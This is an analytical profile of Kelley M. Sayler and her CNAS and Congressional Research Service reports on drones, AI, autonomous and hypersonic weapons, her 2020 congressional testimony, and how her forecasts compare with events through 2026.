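# Kelley M. Sayler: Career and Reports for Congress on Military Technology

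## Her career and the two institutions she wrote for

Kelley M. Sayler writes about military technology for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the part of the Library of Congress that researches policy questions for members and committees of the US Congress. Her subjects include artificial intelligence (AI), autonomous weapons and hypersonic weapons, which fly at least five times the speed of sound. Members use CRS papers as background when they set the Pentagon's budget and write the laws it works under. Introducing Sayler as a witness at a January 2020 hearing, Representative Marc Veasey of Texas said members "really depend on" CRS for expertise on almost any subject that comes before them, according to the printed record, the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *AI, UAVs, Hypersonics, and Autonomous Systems* (2021). He was welcoming a guest and speaking of CRS as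 a whole, so his remark doesn't show how widely members read any of her papers.

Before CRS, Sayler worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and security. Her papers for the two employers cover some of the same subjects, but the rules allowed her to recommend policies at CNAS, which she did, while at CRS she sets out options for legislators without choosing among them. Readers looking for her own views therefore need to check first which of the two published a paper.

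### Education and posts

The public record of her career is short, consisting mostly of Veasey's introduction, a few lines on the CNAS website and the job titles beside her name on reports.

Sayler has a master's degree from Baylor University in Texas and took some classes at the University of Texas at Arlington. Both facts come from Veasey, who was pointing out her Texas connections to a Texas audience. He mentioned the Baylor degree in both his spoken introduction and the written statement he submitted, but mentioned the Arlington classes only in the introduction, which he gave in a lecture hall on that campus. He didn't say what subject the master's degree was in or what her first degree was, and CNAS's *Kelley Sayler*, the think tank's profile of her, doesn't mention her education.

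She also served in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the secretary's own staff at the Pentagon. The hearing transcript of Veasey's speech has "Office of Security and Defense", which is a slip or a mishearing, but his written statement, in the appendix to the same volume, has the correct name. Neither version includes her job there or the years she held it.

By September 2013 Sayler was a research associate at CNAS. That month FitzGerald, Sayler and Brimley (2013), in *Game Changers*, warned that advanced technology was spreading fast enough to threaten the American lead in weapons. Her co-authors were a vice president of CNAS and the director of its new Technology and National Security Program. CNAS (2013) presented *Game Changers* as the program's first report. Sayler's work was not yet limited to technology. A month later her name was also on *Building Better Generals*, in which Barno,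 Bensahel and colleagues (2013) argued that twelve years of irregular warfare and a shrinking budget risked leaving the officer corps badly prepared. They asked for new spending on how the forces educate, assign and evaluate their most senior officers. An event notice for that report from CNAS (2013) placed her in the Responsible Defense Program.

Military technology had become her main subject by June 2015, when CNAS published her study of drones and listed her as an associate fellow. Her CNAS profile now lists her as a former fellow with the Defense Strategies and Assessments Program and the Future of Warfare Initiative. It gives no employment dates, but the first item under her recent work is a piece on the top military stories of 2016, which suggests that she was still publishing there around the end of that year.

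The date she joined CRS is also missing, but she was there by 30 January 2019, the date of the earliest known CRS paper under her name, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Her title was Analyst in Advanced Technology and Global Security. She still had that title at the 2020 hearing and on 1 November 2022, when CRS issued a new version of her survey report, *Emerging Military Technologies* (Sayler, 2022).

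About two years passed between the last item on the CNAS profile and the first known CRS paper. No source places her Pentagon service in that gap, and it could as easily have come before September 2013.

### What CNAS and CRS allow an author to do

Kurt M. Campbell and Michèle A. Flournoy founded CNAS, a tax-exempt nonprofit, in February 2007. On *About the Project*, a page for its drone research, CNAS describes its work as independent and non-partisan and says it aims to "shape and elevate the national security debate". It writes for policymakers, experts and the public, and seeks to influence them by arguing for particular policies. *Game Changers* urged Congress to pass a law requiring the Defense Department to report every year on its research and development. It also called for a permanent task force on next-generation technology inside the department, and a series of war games, run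 over several years, on how new technology might change military competition.

CNAS takes no institutional position on policy questions, so these recommendations belong to the people who signed them. Sayler wrote *Game Changers* with two co-authors and *Building Better Generals* with three. Both groups included people much more senior than her, and it is impossible to say which proposals were hers. The 2015 drone study, *A World of Proliferated Drones*, is better evidence of her own judgement because she is its only author. A note in its front matter assigns the views in the study, and any errors, to her alone (Sayler 2015).

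According to the same front matter, CNAS had more than 100 funders, including private foundations, government agencies, companies and individuals, and the Smith Richardson Foundation paid for the drone project. CNAS states that it keeps sole editorial control, but warns that some of the organisations mentioned in the study give it money. The study uses aircraft from Boeing, Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems as examples of types of drone. CNAS does not specify in the note which of the organisations mentioned were donors, and refers readers to a list on its website. The funding is not evidence that a funder influenced the text, but it is a reason to know who the funders were. The question does not come up in the same form at CRS.

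Congress funds the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which by law works exclusively for Congress. CRS dates its work to 1914 and submits an annual report, such as its *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2018* (2019), to a joint committee of the House and Senate. In its statement of neutrality, which a library guide at West Texas A&M University reproduces, CRS promises "timely, objective, and authoritative research and analysis" to members of both chambers, regardless of party. Urging one side's policy would break that promise to the other side, so CRS authors describe options and report who favours them without recommending one.

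The January 2019 report on AI is a good example of the method. On whether the Pentagon spends enough on AI, it first cites the general in charge of the department's best-known AI programme, who had named funding as a barrier, and an Army advisory board that had called funding insufficient. Some experts wanted more money so that the United States could keep pace with its competitors. Critics answered that the military should draw on commercial research, since companies already take products 90 percent of the way to a usable military application. Others doubted that this would work unless the Pentagon changed how it buys things. The report does not settle the question. It comes closest to advice at the start of the passage, where it says that Congress "may consider" whether current funding is adequate. The same two words introduce the paragraphs on autonomous weapons and on foreign competition.

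The report is neutral between American legislators, but that neutrality has limits. It concludes that decisions by Congress may be critical to the "continued efficacy of the U.S. military". Its intended readers already agree that the military should stay effective and that AI may help it do so, so the report doesn't argue for either view, though other readers might want it to.

Sayler may well choose the subjects of her Congressional Research Service (CRS) papers herself. Analysts initiate most reports, though requests from congressional aides prompt some, according to *What is a CRS report?*, a page on EveryCRSReport, a site that republishes the papers. CRS also gives Congress confidential memoranda, briefings and answers to individual questions, and anything Sayler has written for a single member in that form is not public.

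### Reports, In Focus papers and Insights

For most of its history, CRS could not legally provide its papers to the public. Congress removed the ban in 2018 in a spending act, Public Law 115-141, which also ordered the creation of a public website. A catalogue entry for the Congressional Research Service's *CRS reports* (2018) quotes the agency's account of the change. Sayler's known CRS papers all date from after the change, which is one reason her work there is much easier to follow than that of earlier analysts. However, under the rules in the Congressional Research Service's *About Site & FAQs*, staff may assist only Congress, and journalists have to go through a central press address.

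Three kinds of CRS paper matter for her work. Duke Law's *Sources for CRS Reports* (2019), a guide by law librarians, describes Reports as the comprehensive research studies for which CRS is best known. They open with a summary and a table of contents and can be very long; the January 2019 report on AI has more than 240 footnotes. The Library of Congress (2019) described the In Focus as a two-page briefing for busy readers when it began putting them online. An Insight is a short analysis of a narrow or fast-moving issue. A paper's number starts with R for a Report, IF for an In Focus, and IN for an Insight.

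The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on emerging technologies (IF11105, February 2019) is a two-page In Focus that introduces six technologies: AI, lethal autonomous weapons, hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, biotechnology and quantum technology. Sayler's long survey report, R46458, covers the same six with room for evidence and rival opinions. An argument may be missing from an In Focus only because it didn't fit in two pages.

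The biggest difficulty in citing CRS papers is that a revised paper keeps its number, though its facts, emphasis and even authors can change. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Hoadley and Lucas, 2018), numbered R45178, first came out on 26 April 2018. Daniel S. Hoadley was an Air Force officer on a fellowship at CRS, and Nathan J. Lucas managed a research section there. Nine months later, the report listed Sayler as the contact, with a note that Hoadley had originally written it and she had updated it. Lucas was no longer credited. East Carolina University's library catalogue still lists the whole series under Hoadley and Lucas.

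An update can change a report substantially. In the April 2018 version of R45178, the Congressional Research Service told Congress that the Pentagon had not acted on a 2016 recommendation to set up a central office for AI. By January 2019 the Pentagon was setting up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, with a six-year budget of $1.75 billion, and the report covered that instead. A citation of R45178 without a date could refer to either version.

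Other changes are matters of judgement, and since the note credits the update to Sayler alone, they are a rare example of her editing another author's prose. The summary's description of AI changed from "unpredictable" in 2018 to "may also be unpredictable" in 2019. The introduction no longer mentioned an open letter to the United Nations in which Elon Musk and other technology leaders warned about autonomous weapons, but the summary gained a question for Congress about how to balance military AI research with ethical considerations. The 2018 text offered Congress the option of creating a separate budget line for AI to make the spending easier to see. The 2019 text described the lack of such a line as an obstacle to measuring the spending, but added that a separate line might bring "a false precision" of its own. These edits mostly make the report more cautious, as CRS asks of its authors,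 so they reveal little about her opinions. Much of the rest of the prose may still be Hoadley's, so it is safe to quote a sentence from the 2019 version as something CRS published under Sayler's name, but much less safe to treat it as her own wording.

Even a report that Sayler wrote from the start needs to be cited by date, because it may exist in more than one version. CRS issued *Emerging Military Technologies* (Sayler, 2020) on 17 July 2020 and a revised version under the same number on 4 August. The July text is still in circulation because the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's research library, has a copy. CRS papers are government works without copyright, so anyone may reproduce them whole, and old versions stay on other websites long after CRS has replaced them.

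Since March 2025 the papers have been on Congress.gov, the legislature's main public website, where the Library of Congress (2025) provides search filters for author, type, date and status. A search by author will find Sayler's papers, but not which version an earlier writer was quoting. A citation therefore needs the date as well as the report number. For example, the version of 30 January 2019 and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020) are both numbered R45178.

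## Her drone research at CNAS, 2013 to 2016

When Sayler began publishing at CNAS, drones were only one of the technologies she covered. *Game Changers*, a 2013 paper by FitzGerald and colleagues including Sayler, warned that the United States could lose its lead in weapons. It covered autonomous drones, 3D printing, directed-energy weapons, cyber capabilities and ways of enhancing human performance. The paper argued that a leading country has less incentive than a weaker rival to develop revolutionary weapons because it has less to gain from them. It also predicted that private companies would drive much of the innovation.

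Two naval writers reviewed the report a month later. Scott Cheney-Peters, a US Navy reservist, accepted the warning but found the framework behind it muddled, with some terms never explained. Przemek Krajewski, a Polish blogger, thought the three authors had undercut their own emphasis on technology. They had written that a technology changes war only when it meets a relevant problem and someone has a concept for using it. Their example was the German victory over France in 1940, but France and Britain also had tanks, aircraft and radios, and Germany won through the way it combined them. Krajewski's objection is a good one, and it also applies to Sayler's later work on drones, where much depends on what people decide to do with a machine that anyone can buy.

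### The 2015 primer

On 10 June 2015 CNAS published Sayler's *A World of Proliferated Drones: A Technology Primer*, the first report of a project on how states would behave once drones were common. The primer described the drones themselves. CNAS planned further reports and international war games to explore questions such as whether states would shoot down a drone more readily than an aircraft with a pilot inside, and whether that would be an act of war. In a foreword, Paul Scharre and Ben FitzGerald, who directed the two CNAS programmes behind the project, complained that earlier writing had concentrated on advanced military drones while people were already causing trouble with much simpler ones.

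Sayler sorted drones into four classes by how easily a given buyer can get one and how much industry and infrastructure it takes to build or operate one. Drones that require more industry and infrastructure tend to be harder to get, since few buyers can afford an aircraft that needs a runway and a trained crew.

| Class | Cost | Range and payload | Users in 2015 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Hundreds to a few thousand dollars | A few kilometres; a few kilograms | Anyone, including Islamic State and the Ukrainian military | DJI Phantom |
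| Midsize military and commercial | Tens of thousands to about two million dollars | Up to a couple of hundred kilometres; up to a couple of hundred kilograms | 87 countries; Hamas, Hezbollah and Libyan rebels | Boeing Insitu ScanEagle |
| Large military-specific | Millions of dollars | Several hundred to a few thousand kilometres; over 1,000 kilograms | Trained militaries with standing infrastructure | General Atomics Reaper |
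| Stealth combat | No figure | No figures; 5 to 24 hours in the air | The United States only; eleven other countries had programmes | Lockheed Martin RQ-170 |

Sayler warned in an endnote that the classes were a convenience for organising the discussion. Drones form a continuum, and the line between military and commercial models was already blurring. For example, she discussed the Scout, a commercial drone that Libyan rebels used to find government artillery, among the midsize drones. It weighed just over a kilogram, fitted in a backpack and took less than a day to learn, while some midsize drones can lift a hundred times its weight.

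Citing counts by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Matthew Fuhrmann, Sayler reported that over 90 states and non-state groups had drones of some kind. Ten countries had armed ones: the United States, Britain, France, Israel, China, Iran, Pakistan, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Another 20 were developing them. For the arms trade she used figures from the *Guardian*, in which armed drones made up 11 of the 428 drones transferred between countries in 2010–14, 5 of 317 in 2005–09, and none of 813 in the twenty years before that. Sayler described the number as steadily increasing. It did rise, but by only six aircraft between the last two periods, which a single contract could explain. The 20 development programmes are stronger evidence that armed drones were spreading, because transfer figures leave out the drones countries build for themselves.

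Her most technical passage is about how far a large drone can fly without a satellite link. The radio signals she had in mind travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth eventually cuts a drone off from its ground station. For a drone at 23,000 feet, or about 7 kilometres, Sayler assumed a limit of 300 kilometres. This is close to the calculated distance to the horizon, which from height *h* is roughly √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres. At 7 kilometres, the formula gives 299 kilometres.

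A second drone, 200 to 300 kilometres out, could relay the signals. Both aircraft fly high enough that the horizon is about 300 kilometres away, so in principle they could stay in contact when almost 600 kilometres apart. Sayler allowed 400 to 500 kilometres for this second leg, which gives a total reach of 700 to 800 kilometres. Terrain, weather, weak transmitters and jamming would all shorten it. A country without satellites could therefore still send large drones deep into a neighbour's territory, but she expected advanced air defences and fighter aircraft to shoot down any that lacked stealth.

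### Why the cheapest drones worried her most

In military writing, "overmatch" means the ability to defeat an opponent's forces or defences. Sayler argued that hobbyist drones, rather than the most advanced ones, "perhaps hold the greatest potential" for overmatch against the United States in the near term. Anyone could get them, and they were improving quickly in a booming market. Revenue at DJI, the largest manufacturer, had grown from $130 million in 2013 to $500 million in 2014. Defenders who did not expect a small drone would struggle to notice it, and investigators might be unable to trace one assembled from parts.

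She compared cheap drones to roadside bombs, crude devices that killed thousands of Americans in Iraq and Afghanistan. Enemy aircraft had not killed a member of the US ground forces since the Korean War, but she wrote that cheap drones could end that period of safety. Later, when one operator could control many drones at once, an attacker might use large numbers of them to overwhelm the defences of a ship or a base.

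In 2015 she had little direct evidence for this. Islamic State had flown a hobby drone for surveillance, the Ukrainian military was using modified Phantoms against Russian-backed rebels, and, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, authorities in four countries had foiled at least six potential terrorist attacks with drones since 2011. To show what a base stood to lose, she cited a 2012 raid on Camp Bastion in Afghanistan, in which Taliban fighters without drones destroyed or badly damaged eight Harrier jets. Sayler was extrapolating from sales and analogies, and she signaled this by writing "perhaps" and "could."

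Sayler also uses "overmatch" to mean two different things. Killing soldiers on patrol does an army serious harm, but roadside bombs did that for years without defeating American forces in battle. Closing a base or sinking a ship would be closer to the usual meaning, but that would take the large coordinated attacks she expected further in the future. Her suggestion that even an individual might achieve overmatch is the least supported claim in the study.

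She wrote that "preventing the proliferation of armed drones is impossible." She argued that the United States could still influence how other countries used them through its public statements, sales to like-minded partners and, above all, its own conduct. But she offered no case in which American restraint or example had changed another country's use of drones, so this claim was an assertion. She left open whether drones would make the world more dangerous. They might tempt states into cross-border attacks, or they might calm a crisis by letting each side see what the other was doing.

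### The forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Her central prediction, that American ground troops would again face attack from the air, has come true. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, date the change in scale to October 2023. On 17 October, Iranian-backed militias launched two drones at al-Asad air base in Iraq. US forces shot down one, but the other, though damaged, got through and injured several troops. During the Iran war, a drone evaded defence systems and killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, according to an Army investigation reported in ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026). In July, a combined missile and drone attack in Jordan killed two more service members, though the missiles may have killed them (Simkins, 2026, *2 US troops killed, 1 missing after Iranian missile, drone attack*).

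She was wrong about which drone would do the most harm to Americans. The drone that killed six US soldiers in Kuwait was a jet-powered Shahed, according to Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026). The Shahed is a military weapon built by a state. Her 2015 study describes something close to it in the chapter on midsize drones, where she expected more of them to carry explosives on one-way missions and singled out Iran for supplying armed groups. But in her classes of drones, long range came with high cost and heavy infrastructure. Pettyjohn and Campbell write that Iran's attack drones are cheap enough to buy in bulk and can hit targets hundreds of miles away. These drones therefore combine the price of one of her classes with the range of another.

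The war in Ukraine fits her ranking better. Both armies have used small commercial drones for surveillance and attack, and drones of various kinds are now essential on the front line. But lone attackers with shop-bought drones have mattered much less than she feared. The armies in Ukraine are large and backed by industry, and the attacks on US forces since 2023 came from Iran or from groups it had armed.

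The result at sea was mixed. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls parts of Yemen, launched 315 attacks on ships in the Red Sea between November 2023 and December 2024, using missiles as well as drones. None directly damaged an American warship, but the Navy fired over a billion dollars' worth of interceptors, and its secretary called the remaining stocks "dangerously low". Sayler had imagined many cheap drones overwhelming a ship's defences in a single attack. The Houthis had a better chance of using up the interceptors over many months, a danger she hadn't discussed.

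Her warning about large drones without stealth held up well. Houthi air defences shot down at least a dozen American Reapers. Two of her other forecasts were slow to come true. In September 2025 Pettyjohn and Campbell still expected truly autonomous swarms "before long". They also listed two Chinese stealth drones as in development, ten years after Sayler had predicted that China and others would join the United States in operating stealth drones. She gave no dates, so it is hard to call either forecast wrong. She also expected jamming to lose its value once small drones could navigate without GPS. Some drones now avoid jamming by a simpler method, a fibre-optic cable back to the operator, but American ships reportedly used electronic warfare with success in the Red Sea. Pettyjohn and Campbell also work at CNAS and want the Pentagon to spend more on counter-drone weapons, so their account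 is not a fully independent test of a CNAS study.

### Drones for the American side

A year after the primer, Sayler wrote *The Promise of Unmanned Systems in the Asia-Pacific* (2016), about what drones could do for the United States and its allies. It began with a problem of distance that she had examined that February in *Red Alert*, a report on threats to aircraft carriers. Fighters on American carriers could fly about 1,100 kilometres and return without refuelling. China had one anti-ship missile with a range of about 1,500 kilometres and was developing another that could reach 3,000 to 4,000. In a war, the carriers would have to either stay too far away for their aircraft to be useful or come closer and risk being sunk.

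Her answer was a stealthy drone that could take off from a carrier, fly further than a crewed fighter and attack Chinese defences on the first day of a war. The Navy had already flown a prototype, the X-47B, and she wanted the Navy to require a strong strike capability in the aircraft that followed. She also wanted stealthy surveillance drones. The existing Global Hawk can watch an area for 24 hours at a stretch in peacetime, but China could shoot it down.

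Sayler noted that China planned to buy over 41,000 drones between 2014 and 2023 for about $10.5 billion. That is roughly $256,000 each, which fits her judgement that most would be fairly simple. The planned total now looks small because the Chinese military ordered a million one-way attack drones in 2024 for delivery by 2026, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell.

The paper also contains specific export advice, which the primer lacks. American policy at the time set a "strong presumption of denial" against selling advanced drones. Sayler wanted the rules to match those for crewed aircraft. Under her proposal, countries trusted with the F-35 stealth fighter, such as Japan, South Korea or Australia, would be able to buy stealth drones, and countries flying older American fighters would be eligible for armed drones without stealth. This advice follows from her view that drones would spread anyway.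 She did not address the obvious worry that looser American rules would speed up the spread or make it harder to ask other sellers for restraint. The Japanese government funded the project for which she wrote the paper, as CNAS disclosed, and Japan stood to gain from the change.

That same month, she and Scharre argued in Defense One's *The B-21 Bomber Should Be Unmanned on Day 1* (2016) that the Air Force's new stealth bomber should have the option of flying without a crew as soon as it entered service. The Air Force already planned to add that option eventually. Without pilots who would tire, a bomber could refuel in the air, stay up for days and wait near enemy territory for a mobile missile launcher to appear. They expected the extra cost to be marginal because autopilots already handled much of the flying, and they thought automation would save money on training. They thought the main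 obstacle was the culture of the Air Force, which had only recently approved automatic take-off and landing for the Reaper.

They did not want software to make the decisions in combat. Pilots in other aircraft would fly alongside and keep command of the mission. Those pilots would also get tired, which weakens the argument from endurance. Crewed aircraft could perhaps take turns, but the article doesn't explain how.

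The first objections were about money and readiness. The Fiscal Times' *An Air Force Without Pilots* (June 2016) pointed to the F-35, whose programme cost had climbed to nearly $400 billion without an uncrewed version, and noted that contractors were still trying to make autonomous technology reliable. In October, veterans of the B-2, the existing stealth bomber, argued for keeping pilots at an event on Capitol Hill, though they were not replying directly to the article. According to *Former B-2 Pilot to Air Force* (2016), retired Colonel Melvin Deaile wanted people aboard who could save the aircraft in an emergency and check a target with their own eyes before bombing it. Each bomber costs about $550 million, so saving the aircraft matters even when no life is at stake. General Robin Rand, who commanded the bomber force, also preferred a human aboard, particularly for nuclear missions. He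 and the two authors had less to argue about on nuclear missions, since the Air Force had ruled out flying them without a crew and the two authors did not ask it to reconsider.

The veterans' own experience supports both sides. Their 70-hour mission to bomb Afghanistan in 2001 shows that crews can manage very long flights. But one of them compared it to two days in a "small closet", according to Breaking Defense's *Keep The Pilots For B-21*, and Sayler and Scharre wanted to remove that sort of limit.

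In July 2026 the Air Force announced a standard crew of two pilots for the B-21, saying this best suits the bomber's missions (U.S. Air Force, *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*). It had also considered one pilot and a weapons officer, as Trevithick (2026) explains in *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot*. The original requirements included an uncrewed mode, or at least the means to add one quickly, and the design may already contain much of the automation that mode would need. But the first B-21s, due at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota in 2027, will have two pilots each, as the B-2 veterans had wanted.

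## Her 2020 testimony and survey reports on military technology

After moving to CRS, Sayler testified on 22 January 2020 in Arlington, Texas, before the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe. The Helsinki Commission, as it is usually called, is made up mostly of members of Congress and monitors how countries keep the security and human rights promises they made in the 1975 Helsinki Accords. The other witnesses were William Inboden, who ran a national security centre at the University of Texas at Austin, and Chris Jenks, a law professor and former Army lawyer. The hearing lasted little more than an hour, but Sayler answered questions from members and students without a prepared text, so it is better evidence of her own thinking than most of her CRS papers.

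In her opening remarks she covered AI, lethal autonomous weapons and hypersonic weapons. Her written statement added directed-energy weapons and biotechnology, and discussed each technology country by country. She organised her survey report in much the same way six months later, so the statement looks like an early version of it.

### AI and hypersonic weapons, then and now

Sayler told the commission that the US government had no official definition of AI, but that the term generally meant "a computer system capable of human-level cognition". Her written statement divided AI into narrow systems, which perform only the task their developers trained them for, and general systems, which could do many tasks and "do not yet—and may never—exist". All the military uses she listed, such as logistics, surveillance and cyber operations, were narrow, so they would not count as AI on a strict reading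 of her definition.

In January 2026, CRS was still telling Congress that the government had no official definition of AI and that general AI was hypothetical, according to *U.S. Congress Signals Where the Next U.S. Wars Will Be Won* (2026), an account of a CRS primer by the trade site Army Recognition. The division between narrow and general AI no longer works well because a single language model now writes software, does research mathematics and summarises documents. Such a model isn't narrow in Sayler's sense, whether or not it counts as general.

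In 2020 the Pentagon reportedly had over 600 active AI projects and $927 million a year in unclassified AI funding. It had more than 685 projects by April 2022, and Sayler gave the same number in February 2024, probably without a new count. Her papers put AI funding at $2.5 billion for fiscal year 2021 (including autonomy), about $874 million for 2022 and about $1.8 billion for 2024. Actual spending may not have varied this much, because totals for both funding and projects depend on whose definition of AI is used. According to a November 2020 Congressional Research Service report, the Pentagon's inspector general had found that each military service defined AI differently, and that people within one service sometimes disagreed too.

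Sayler called China the United States' most ambitious competitor in AI. China was working on facial recognition, uncrewed vehicles and swarms, and its government could draw directly on the work of companies and universities. Russia lagged behind both countries, though it aimed to robotise 30 percent of its military equipment by 2025. Some analysts thought that a shrinking budget and a weak technology industry would hold Russia back. Others replied that Russia had caused plenty of trouble online without ever leading in internet technology. Sayler's overall ranking hardly changed afterwards. In 2024, as in 2020, she wrote that the United States led in many of these technologies. Her claim that China and Russia were "making steady progress" was also unchanged, but it was too general for events to disprove.

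Her statements on hypersonic weapons are easier to check. These weapons manoeuvre in flight, which makes them hard to intercept. Some glide to the target after a rocket launch, and others have their own engines. In January 2020 Russia said it had just put its Avangard glider into service, and some analysts expected a Chinese glider that year. Sayler thought the United States was unlikely to field a hypersonic weapon before 2022, and in answer to a question she said it would take "probably two or three more years". She was right about 2022, but her estimate of two or three years was too optimistic, because the United States still had none in service in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) primer that Army Recognition describes. Russia by then had Avangard and a second weapon, Tsirkon. CRS reported in May 2026 that China has deployed the DF-17, a missile that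 can carry a glider.

Veasey asked her whether the United States was falling behind. She said it depended on the measure. Russia and China were ahead on timing, but their weapons could carry nuclear warheads, while the American ones would carry conventional explosives and so had to land much closer to the target. For that reason, she called the American systems "more technologically sophisticated." CRS still makes the point about accuracy in its 2026 primer. The need for greater accuracy helps explain the American delay, but in 2020 she was comparing American designs with weapons that Russia, at least, said it already had.

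### Three unscripted answers

Representative Ron Wright asked all three witnesses which technology frightened them most. Jenks described drones that follow a person everywhere and constant surveillance by the state. Inboden shared that fear and added weapons entirely outside human control. The closest precedent he knew was a system that the Soviet Union began building in the 1980s to launch its missiles if an American strike killed its leaders. Sayler didn't name one, answering, "I would hesitate to say that any specific technology is inherently bad." She said the important thing was how people used a technology and what rules they had in place, which was "really a question of policy".

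Her answer may partly reflect professional caution, since one side of the debate could quote a CRS analyst who said that autonomous weapons frighten her. But she could have declined to answer, and instead she gave an opinion that many people dispute. Minutes earlier she had told Veasey that some people believe autonomous weapons would be inherently indiscriminate, meaning that they could not reliably spare civilians. If they are right, better policy would not fix the problem, because it lies in the weapon itself.

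Her answer fits the rest of her work. Earlier in the hearing she had described new technologies as "tools in the hands of a commander", of little use without trained forces and a plan for employing them, and *Game Changers*, which she co-wrote, had made much the same argument in 2013. The weakness of her answer is that a technology can be harmless in itself and still make harm more likely or harder to prevent. Jenks, for example, said that countries might use force more readily if they could do it without risking their own soldiers.

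Representative Colin Allred worried that China and Russia would pass autonomous weapons to countries such as North Korea and Iran, and he asked how to stop the weapons from spreading. Sayler replied that an arms control treaty would be difficult to police because a weapon's software makes it autonomous. The same machine could have one mode in which a person chooses the target and another in which it chooses and attacks by itself. Inspectors can't tell which modes a drone has by looking at it, so checking compliance would be harder than counting missiles. They would need the code, and governments would have to hand over company secrets and classified information. Sayler ended her answer with "Not to say it's not feasible, but" before Veasey turned to the audience.

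The argument is sound, and the problem may be worse than she said, because a government could show inspectors one version of the software and install another the next day. But her argument doesn't settle whether a treaty would be worthwhile. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, yet most countries have joined it. The Soviet Union, though, violated it by running a large biological weapons programme, as Sayler noted in her written statement. She made neither point in her answer to Allred, and nothing in that answer shows that she opposed a ban.

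An engineering student then asked whom to blame when an autonomous weapon goes wrong. Sayler said that campaigning groups believe nobody could be held accountable, while the US government and some others say that the existing rules would apply: manufacturers are liable for faulty products, and commanders must check that using a weapon in a particular place would be lawful. She gave the campaigners' view in one sentence, without their reasons. They usually argue that a commander may be unable to foresee what such a weapon will do, and that a court can hardly punish someone for an outcome that nobody intended or could predict. Sayler raised a similar concern when she added, as her own view, that a country would need to know that the weapon would perform as expected in realistic conditions. American policy requires testing for this, but she said most countries had no policy on these weapons.

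Her written statement has a similar slant. Some analysts "have noted" that autonomous weapons could strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians, while the campaigners object to a "perceived" lack of accountability and a "perceived" inability to obey the laws of war. This wording suggests that the analysts are right and the campaigners may be mistaken, though both claims were predictions about weapons that, by her account, mostly didn't exist yet. Jenks disagreed that the weapons were mostly still to come. Using what he took to be the same definition, he said that the United States and its allies had fielded weapons with an autonomous mode since the early 1980s, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft.

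It isn't always easy to tell when Sayler is speaking for herself. She began several answers with "I think", but one of these introduced a quotation from the National Defense Strategy. She may also share a view that she attributes to "some analysts". In her opening remarks, she said "some analysts have suggested" that swarms of drones could overwhelm a defender, an argument she had made herself in 2015. At CRS, she attributed it to others and also raised the possibility that cheap laser shots would favour the defender. Her clearest personal judgements at the hearing were that no technology is inherently bad, that autonomy is hard to verify and that the effects of all these weapons on international security are "difficult if not impossible to predict".

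### *Emerging Military Technologies*

The survey report, R46458, first came out in July 2020 and had grown to 39 pages by its latest known version, dated 22 February 2024. For each technology, Sayler describes American, Chinese and Russian programmes, then any international rules, and ends with questions for Congress. Her testimony had covered all six technologies except quantum technology. Quantum technology could eventually affect sensors, encryption and communications, but the Congressional Research Service wrote in January 2026 that it was still too immature for most military uses.

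Her testimony shows why directed energy and biotechnology belonged on the list. Lasers were attractive because each shot cost little and the supply of shots was almost unlimited. The Navy had put a 30-kilowatt laser on a ship in 2014, and its successors in 2020 could reach about 150 kilowatts, but stopping a cruise missile would take around 300. Cheap gene editing might help armies treat wounds or improve soldiers' performance, but it might also let more countries and groups make biological weapons. She warned that America's rivals might be less restrained in using it.

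After the six chapters come the issues for Congress:

- **Funding.** Is there enough money for these technologies, and does it stay steady from year to year?
- **Management.** Who at the Pentagon is in charge of them? GAO, the audit agency of Congress, has found that the department's research and engineering office has no legal power to certify the services' budgets, so it has limited means of making them follow common priorities.
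- **Workforce.** How can the Pentagon recruit technology workers and keep them?
- **Acquisition.** Can the military buy commercial technology while it is still new? Companies have long said that they might lose their intellectual property if they work with the Pentagon, as the Congressional Research Service reported in its paper on AI.
- **Protection from theft.** How closely should the government watch foreign buyers? In 2017 President Trump stopped a Chinese firm from acquiring Lattice Semiconductor, an American chip company.
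- **Governance.** Which rules should apply to the technologies themselves? Sayler gave this less than a page in November 2022 and more than a page in February 2024.

Some of the issues conflict. Tighter protection can deter the companies and researchers that the military wants to attract, and some of the organizations she cites in the AI paper wanted narrower controls for that reason. The list is not ranked by importance, so Congress is left to decide what to give up.

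The AI chapter changed less than the technology did. In April 2022 Sayler kept the definition from her testimony but attributed it to policymakers, who "generally use the term" that way. This was more accurate but didn't remove the contradiction with narrow AI. By February 2024 she had added a third category, artificial superintelligence, which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". She took the definition from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and wrote that such systems, like general AI, might never exist. OpenAI had released ChatGPT more than a year earlier, but her introduction to the chapter didn't mention the large language models behind it.

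Most of that introduction is about how narrow AI fails, and this part has aged better. Her main example is an experiment in which an AI system correctly identified a photograph of a panda. Researchers then added a faint pattern of distortion to the picture. People could see no difference, but the system now labelled the animal a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. An enemy could use the same trick against software that picks out targets, and an operator who relied on the confidence score would have no warning. Sayler also warned that hidden bias in training data could lead a weapon to mistake one person for another and kill a civilian.

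In the same chapter, she covered deepfakes, which are realistic forgeries of images, sound or video. Some analysts wanted social media platforms to label altered material and show where and when it originated. Others were worried about free speech and preferred to rely on existing law and on educating the public.

### *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*

For more detail on AI, the survey refers readers to R45178 "by Kelley M. Sayler". That credit overstates her role, since she was updating Hoadley's report. The Congressional Research Service put her name alone on the title page in November 2019, but a footnote in the latest known version, of 10 November 2020, still names him as the original author. By February 2024, the survey was therefore citing a report that was more than three years old and partly written by Hoadley.

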